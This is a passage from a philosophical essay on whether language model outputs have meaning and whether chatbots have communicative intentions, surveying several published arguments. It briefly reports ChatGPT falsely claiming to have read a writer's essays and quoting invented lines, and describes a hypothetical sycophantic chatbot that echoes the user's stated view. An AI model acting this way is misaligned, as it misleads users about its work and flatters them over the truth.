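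The model had still responded to the examples and descriptions. When the same measure was used to compare sets of generated posts with one another, it distinguished pairs with the same target from pairs with different targets with an AUC of 0.918. Qwen seems to vary its style with the target, but within a strong style of its own. For example, one blogger had written a list of links to posts from a year earlier. The imitation based on a description of his style matched his informality, opening with "Cheers!!!", but missed the purpose of his post and reflected on how much a person can grow in a year.

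The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because the bloggers wrote about whatever they liked between 1999 and 2004, while Qwen wrote two or three paragraphs from a summary. The measure had also been trained on human Reddit posts. A second model, GLM-4 32B, also scored below the level for two different bloggers, but its results varied more with the method. Gupta and Ishihara tested assistants available in January 2026, so newer ones may imitate people better.

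Neither study tested a base model, so they can't establish that post-training has left models with one voice, the Assistant's, that shows through every other. The obvious test is to give a base model and its post-trained version the same three reviews by one customer, let each continue with a fourth, and compare the results. If the base model came much closer to the customer's writing without copying the earlier reviews, post-training would be the likely cause of the difference.

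Even then, the loss might be only one of style. Sawant's measure would score a parody that copied a man's mannerisms above a letter from his secretary that got him what he wanted but didn't sound like him. To find out whether post-training weakens a model's grasp of other people's aims, researchers would have to score the fourth review on what it is meant to get the reader to do. For example, they could use customers who had written their first three reviews to warn people off a shop, and check whether the fourth still did.

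## Whether a model's own output carries a communicative intention

A model could perfectly predict a customer's next review, and her wish to warn people off a shop, without warning anyone itself. Petra, a contestant on an imaginary game show, sees a stranger's letter one word at a time and wins ten pounds whenever she guesses the next word. She soon works out that the writer wants a refund for a kettle, which helps her guess most of the remaining words. When she writes "I want my money back", she is representing the writer's intention and using it, so C1 and C2 are both true of her. But she writes it only to win the prize. She doesn't want a refund, and she isn't trying to make a shop believe that she does.

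So proving both of Andreas's claims would not settle whether a language model means anything by what it writes. Whether its *words* mean anything is a separate question. Suppose a chatbot answers a question with "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Philosophers disagree about whether this sentence has a meaning, whether "Madrid" refers to the city, and whether the chatbot means anything by it.

### Outputs without meaning

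Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give the most sceptical answer:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if its producer has certain intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models can't have these intentions and beliefs.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

In support of premise 1, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying kind of bat, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is the sporting kind and assumes she means that. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention seems to settle which kind of bat her word stands for. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think every word depends on intentions in a similar way, because marks and sounds have no meaning of their own and could belong to infinitely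 many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which of the two she is speaking.

The intentions they require can be implicit, so speakers need not consciously resolve to follow a convention. They say implicit intentions amount to "connections from internal representations to output behaviour". Sita, for example, has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to speak, that link is her intention to say something about an animal.

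This definition is close to C2. If a model has an internal state that represents a writer's belief about Madrid, and that state leads it to produce the sentence, then it has roughly this kind of connection. But Sita speaks because of a thought about a bat, while the model produces its sentence because of a representation of what *somebody else* thinks about Madrid. Petra's guesses have the same sort of cause as the model's sentence. To satisfy the definition, a model would also need its own representation of the fact, and that representation would have to lead to the sentence. The network that computed both the true answer to a sum and the answer an untruthful agent would give shows that one system can contain both kinds of representation.

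One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons for premise 2 is that a model receives the same code for "bat" whichever kind of bat the writer meant, so its internal states can't determine which kind is meant. But the code is the same only at the input. Stone and Stojnić point out that a transformer computes new vectors for each word from its context, and they cite evidence that these vectors distinguish the senses of ambiguous words.

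Another reason is that training teaches a model only to predict tokens. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if a model has any implicit intention, it is to predict the next token. That would put it in Petra's position, but a training objective doesn't determine what a model represents in order to meet it. They also contrast how a model computes an answer with how Sita gives directions to New York University, which involves recalling what she believes about the subway. In the blog post *Denotation Without Answerability*, anotherpanacea objects that a description of Sita's neurons wouldn't mention beliefs or intentions either.

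If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the chatbot's sentence about Madrid is neither true nor false. The user can still learn from it by treating it as if a competent English speaker had produced it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning the user supplies "ersatz", and compare the sentence to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like writing. An awkward consequence is that "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" wouldn't be false either, except on the user's interpretation.

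### Words their speaker didn't intend

Stone and Stojnić think criticism of chatbots requires more than this. They discuss an exchange in which ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it had read "every word" of her essays and quoted lines that weren't in them. To complain that these statements were false, we have to take them to mean something. Stone and Stojnić therefore set out three claims that can't all be true:

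1. The output of chatbots is meaningful.
2. Output is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject claim 1. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who regard ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent, reject claim 3. Stone and Stojnić reject claim 2 for people as well as chatbots.

Stone and Stojnić draw part of their evidence from slips of the tongue. Somebody who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "rats" by mistake. Her sentence is false, although she didn't intend to talk about rats. In psychologists' models of speech, a concept activates an entry in a mental store of words, activation spreads to related entries, and sometimes the wrong one is selected. Stone and Stojnić argue that the selected entry determines which word the speaker has used. The entry's history, which goes back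 through other speakers to whoever coined the word, connects it to a conventional meaning. "Racket" for tennis and "racket" for a noise are separate entries with separate histories. Training similarly pushes a language model's vectors for "racket" apart, because the word predicts "serve" in some passages and "din" in others.

They compare a chatbot to a chess program. We can treat the program's output as a legal move even though the program has no intention of following the rules, and we can treat a chatbot's output as English in the same way.

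Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language also settle what pronouns refer to, even though pronouns seem to need an intention more than nouns do, since "her" could stand for almost any woman. One of their examples is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers find this odd because the parallel structure makes "her" refer to Reagan. The sentence would make sense if "her" meant Thatcher, but it still sounds like a mistake after the speaker explains that this was the intended meaning. The rule presumably doesn't depend on the speaker's intention, since it can override an obvious one.

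The slip of the tongue supports a weaker conclusion than Stone and Stojnić need. The woman who says "rats" still intends to speak English and answer the question, and a critic could say that her slip counts as an English word only because of these background intentions. Without them, the case begins to resemble the ant's trail. Stone and Stojnić would reply that a chatbot has a causal connection to English words and the ant does not.

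The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because both can say that Sita used the word for the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the link between her concept and the word an implicit intention. Stone and Stojnić would say that she selected an entry, and deny that this requires an intention. Part of the dispute is therefore about what to call the link. Whether models contain anything with the same function is a factual question, and the evidence about word senses suggests that they contain something like it.

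On Stone and Stojnić's view, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its ordinary meaning and is true. C1 and C2 would make no difference to this verdict, since the meaning never depended on an intention. They would matter to claim 3, for which Stone and Stojnić give several reasons:

- **Texts rather than propositions.** Someone with a communicative intention wants to get a particular proposition across, but the reward model used in post-training scores texts. It may favour certain words whatever they convey. For example, a user asks which of P and Q is right and adds that she thinks it's P. A sycophantic chatbot might answer "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right.
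- **No commitment.** A person who forms an intention commits herself to a course of action and stops considering alternatives that conflict with it. A reward-trained system picks roughly whatever scores best, which needn't involve any such commitment.
- **The wrong people.** Reward models reflect what hired raters tend to prefer. They don't track what the present user believes.
- **No role for recognition.** It is unclear what feature of a reward score would correspond to Grice's requirement about the audience recognising the speaker's intention.

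These are good reasons to think that training doesn't directly reward communicative intentions, but weaker reasons to think that a trained model has none, because a process can produce aims that it doesn't directly select for. Evolution, for example, favoured people who had surviving children, but people also have other aims. If C1 and C2 held for what users believe, a chatbot would represent *this* user's state and choose its words accordingly. That would partly answer the complaint about raters, but it wouldn't supply the commitment or the role for recognition.

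### Reference inherited from human writers

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), gives a fuller account of how "Madrid" could refer to a city that the chatbot has never encountered. He builds on the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of names, in which somebody names a thing and the name then passes from speaker to speaker in a chain. A speaker at the far end can refer to the thing while knowing almost nothing about it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact Gödel proved it, and Lucy has no other beliefs about Peano, but she is still talking about Peano when she repeats the claim to her teacher.

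Koch argues that training extends the chain of use that connects a name to its bearer. A model acquires "Madrid" from people who used it for the city, so the name also refers to the city in the model's output. If he is right, Bender and Koller's octopus could send a message that refers to coconuts without being able to recognise one. Koch applies the argument to names and some general terms. He sets aside the question of what a model itself intends to refer to, and he assumes that models have no human-like mental states.

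That assumption is a problem because Kripke's chain seems to require an intention at every link. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor when she calls the aardvark. Kripke concluded that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Koch argues that reference doesn't require any particular intention that a model might be unable to form. Hattiangadi and Schoubye disagree. They accept that Lucy never thinks about deferring to the website, but say her deference still consists in an implicit intention linking her concept of Peano to his name.

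They also object that a model has a single vector for a name like "Muhammad", which belongs to millions of people, so it isn't clear whose name the model has inherited. "Madrid" has the same problem on a smaller scale, since there is also a Madrid in Iowa. But context such as "capital of Spain" makes the intended city clear, and a transformer can use that context to compute different vectors for the two places.

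Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)*, considers the causal theory needlessly controversial and thinks it would cover only part of the language. He relies instead on the philosopher J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is roughly uttering words of a language in a grammatical order. Green argues that models can do this, so the language they use has its usual meaning. Koch has since defended the causal theory against him. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's causal chain because it holds that a model's names aren't connected to the human chains at all. It argues that the output can still be true or false because of the intentions behind the system's design.

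The three accounts disagree, but on each of them the chatbot's sentence can be true. This depends little on C1 or C2, because the model inherits meaning from writers' words and doesn't have to represent the writers, just as a photocopier makes readable copies without representing anyone. C1 might help with ambiguous names, though. A model that continues a letter from a farmer in Iowa has to infer which Madrid the farmer means before it can predict what she will say about the traffic there.

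### A name the model has just coined

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend a view they call bibliotechnism. It holds that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a photocopier, with no beliefs, desires or intentions, so its text can have only a derivative meaning that comes from human writers. They then raise a problem for this view. If a model produces a name that nobody has used before, it is not obvious how the name could get its meaning from human writers.

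New sentences are compatible with bibliotechnism. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name chosen at random. Given a sentence about Shakespeare's birth, it might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the words come from human use and the program reliably preserves the structure that joins them. A program that draws every word at random doesn't preserve this structure, so if it produced the same sentence, they would count it as a fluke, like sand blown by the wind into the shape of writing. They think modern models resemble the name-swapping program, because models produce intelligible text when trained on intelligible text and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

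Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond to the statistics of their training text, not to its intelligibility. Suppose people spoke English\*, which has the grammar of English but very different meanings, and their writing had exactly the same statistics as ours. A model trained on it would plausibly end up with the same parameters and produce the same outputs. So the parameters alone can't make "Madrid" stand for Madrid. C1 and C2 don't answer this objection, because a researcher who finds a variable for a writer's belief labels it in ordinary English. But a model's words could still get their meaning from the community whose text it learned from, and that community would be different in the two cases.

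Novel names are a harder problem for bibliotechnism. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person, and state some facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, became a leading revolutionary, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction of 1794. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him in the training data. In a harder version of the task, a model draws a picture from keyboard characters, names its parts, and describes them, so both the names and the things they refer to are new.

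A defender of bibliotechnism could say that some human's intention gives the new name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

| Whose intention | Their objection |
|---|---|
| People who gave feedback in post-training | Models without this training can probably do the task well enough too |
| The model's creators | One team might build the model as a chatbot and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, but it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred |
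| The user | A process that generates prompts at random could happen to produce the same request |
| The reader | If a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before rain, people could learn about the weather from it, but it still wouldn't be a word |

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* appeals to design intentions, and the objection about creators also applies to that appeal. If none of the four candidates works, a simple explanation is that the model itself intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. Novel reference would then be some evidence that models have intentions.

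Stone and Stojnić have a plausible alternative. They imagine a friend who writes the same text in the same game while trying to describe Paul Barras, another revolutionary, but misremembers the facts. They judge that the text is still about Robespierre, because he fits the description. Likewise, a chatbot asked to invent a name for a city could write "Velmora is the capital of Spain". "Velmora" would refer to Madrid because "capital" and "Spain" already have meanings and Madrid fits them.

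This considerably weakens novel reference as evidence of an intention, at least when a description identifies the thing named. Lederman and Mahowald could still ask why the text counts as giving something a name, when the same shapes in windblown sand wouldn't. Stone and Stojnić answer that languages have conventions for introducing names, and that a chatbot's output can follow them without an intention.

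C1 and C2 suggest another explanation. A model might coin "Velmora" by predicting what somebody playing the game would write. That player would intend the name to refer to Madrid, so an intention would help to explain the output. But the intention would be a simulated player's, and coining the name doesn't show that the model shares it.

### Intentions as the best explanation

Lederman and Mahowald connect their problem to interpretationism, a view they trace to philosophers including Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers many kinds of situation, and is easy to use. If a woman wants coffee and believes a café sells it, we can predict that she will go there and won't want more after several cups. Atomic physics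 might in principle predict her movements more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation.

An interpretationist can make a similar case for a chatbot. If we say that it believes Madrid is the capital of Spain and intends to answer the user's question, we can predict its reply, even if the user rephrases the question or claims that the capital is Seville. Describing it as a next-word predictor may be accurate, but doesn't by itself let us predict the next word. Lederman and Mahowald say that attitudes might also explain models' partial success with word problems, keeping track of entities and social reasoning. In a preprint, they argued that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should take novel reference as evidence that models have attitudes. In the published version, they say only that interpretationists may hold this.

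The usual objection is that such a test ascribes attitudes too widely, even to a falling apple, which behaves as if it wanted to reach the ground. Lederman and Mahowald reply that ascribing this desire predicts nothing useful, because we have no independent way to tell when the apple has it, and gravity gives much better predictions. They also consider ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Someone might be convinced for an hour that ELIZA had beliefs, but describing it as a lookup table would better predict its mistakes, so the person would be wrong even by the interpretationist's standard.

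These replies address apples and ELIZA but not many other cases. For example, we can accurately and conveniently predict that a thermostat will turn on the heating by supposing that it wants the room at 20°C and believes it is 18°C, although this works only within a narrow range. Lederman and Mahowald accept that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have attitudes, and they stress that it doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. An interpretationist can therefore say that a chatbot has intentions, but this claim is weaker than it sounds.

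It also falls short of what Grice required. The hypothesis that the chatbot wants the user to know the capital explains its answer about Madrid. Grice's condition would add that the chatbot wants her to learn this partly by recognising that it wants her to know. This addition predicts nothing further, and would be useful only if it explained other behaviour, such as giving a hint that works only when the user realises it is a hint.

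Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use a stricter test that considers both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation, and C1 would directly support that part of their case. Interpretationism doesn't need C1, because it doesn't require a belief to correspond to any particular internal state.

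C1 and C2 may still change what an interpretationist should say, because they offer a competing explanation of the model's output. Asked to continue two texts about Spain's capital, a base model might write "Madrid" in an encyclopedia article and "Barcelona" in a confused pupil's exam script. We can explain both answers by supposing that the model predicts what each writer would say, but not by supposing that it believes Madrid is the capital and wants to say so. The more fully C1 and C2 hold for a base model, the more reason there is to ascribe beliefs about Spain to the writers, and to ascribe to the model at most Petra's aim of guessing correctly. A chatbot is harder to classify because it nearly always writes as the same character, the Assistant, whose beliefs and aims explain most of what the chatbot does.

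### Whose intention it would be

Suppose that C1 and C2 hold as fully as possible for a chatbot. It represents an Assistant who intends the user to believe that Madrid is the capital, to recognise this intention, and to be convinced partly by recognising it. This representation leads the chatbot to produce the sentence. The chatbot then represents everything in Grice's formula. The intended audience is also real, unlike the shop in Petra's game, which will never receive her guesses. But the formula requires a speaker who has these intentions, and a chatbot that represents an Assistant who has them doesn't obviously have them itself.

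An actor playing a waiter at a dinner theatre tells a member of the audience that her plate is hot. If he says this line every night, even when the plate is cold, only his character means it, but if he says it so that she won't burn herself, he means it too. We could test which is true by giving her a cold plate, or by checking whether he repeats the warning when she doesn't hear it.

This test works less well for a chatbot. If the user misreads "Madrid" as "Madeira" and the chatbot corrects her, this might show that it was trying to inform her. But a model that only predicted the words of a helpful Assistant would write the same reply. We can separate the actor from the waiter because the actor has aims outside the play. To do the same for a chatbot, we would need to know whether anything in the system apart from the Assistant has aims. If nothing does, we can ascribe the intention to the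 Assistant or say that nobody has it. Interpretationists will probably accept the first option more readily than Hattiangadi and Schoubye will.

In some cases the relevant intention belongs to a person. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, points out that someone who asks a model to draft an email already has a communicative aim, which the draft can carry. If a teacher has a chatbot write "Madrid is the capital of Spain" for a worksheet, checks it and hands it out, she means it, whether or not the chatbot does. C1 and C2 could make the chatbot a better tool for her, because a model that represents her purpose is more likely to write what she would have written.

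Leighton also doubts that Grice's conditions should decide who takes part in language. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" communicates without having intentions about how her parents will recognise what she intends. Leighton concludes that models already take part in linguistic practice because they respond to its norms, for example by changing a claim when challenged. But he doesn't think they *own* those norms, which would mean treating their claims as commitments for which they can be held to account.

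Whether a model takes ownership of its past errors might be a better test than the misread answer. Someone who tells a friend the wrong capital and later discovers the mistake has a reason to correct it, even if the friend hasn't complained. Researchers could give a chatbot access to its old conversations, let it discover an error in one of them while playing a different character, and see whether it tried to tell the user. If it reliably did so whatever character it was playing, it would be harder to argue that only the Assistant had intended to inform the user.
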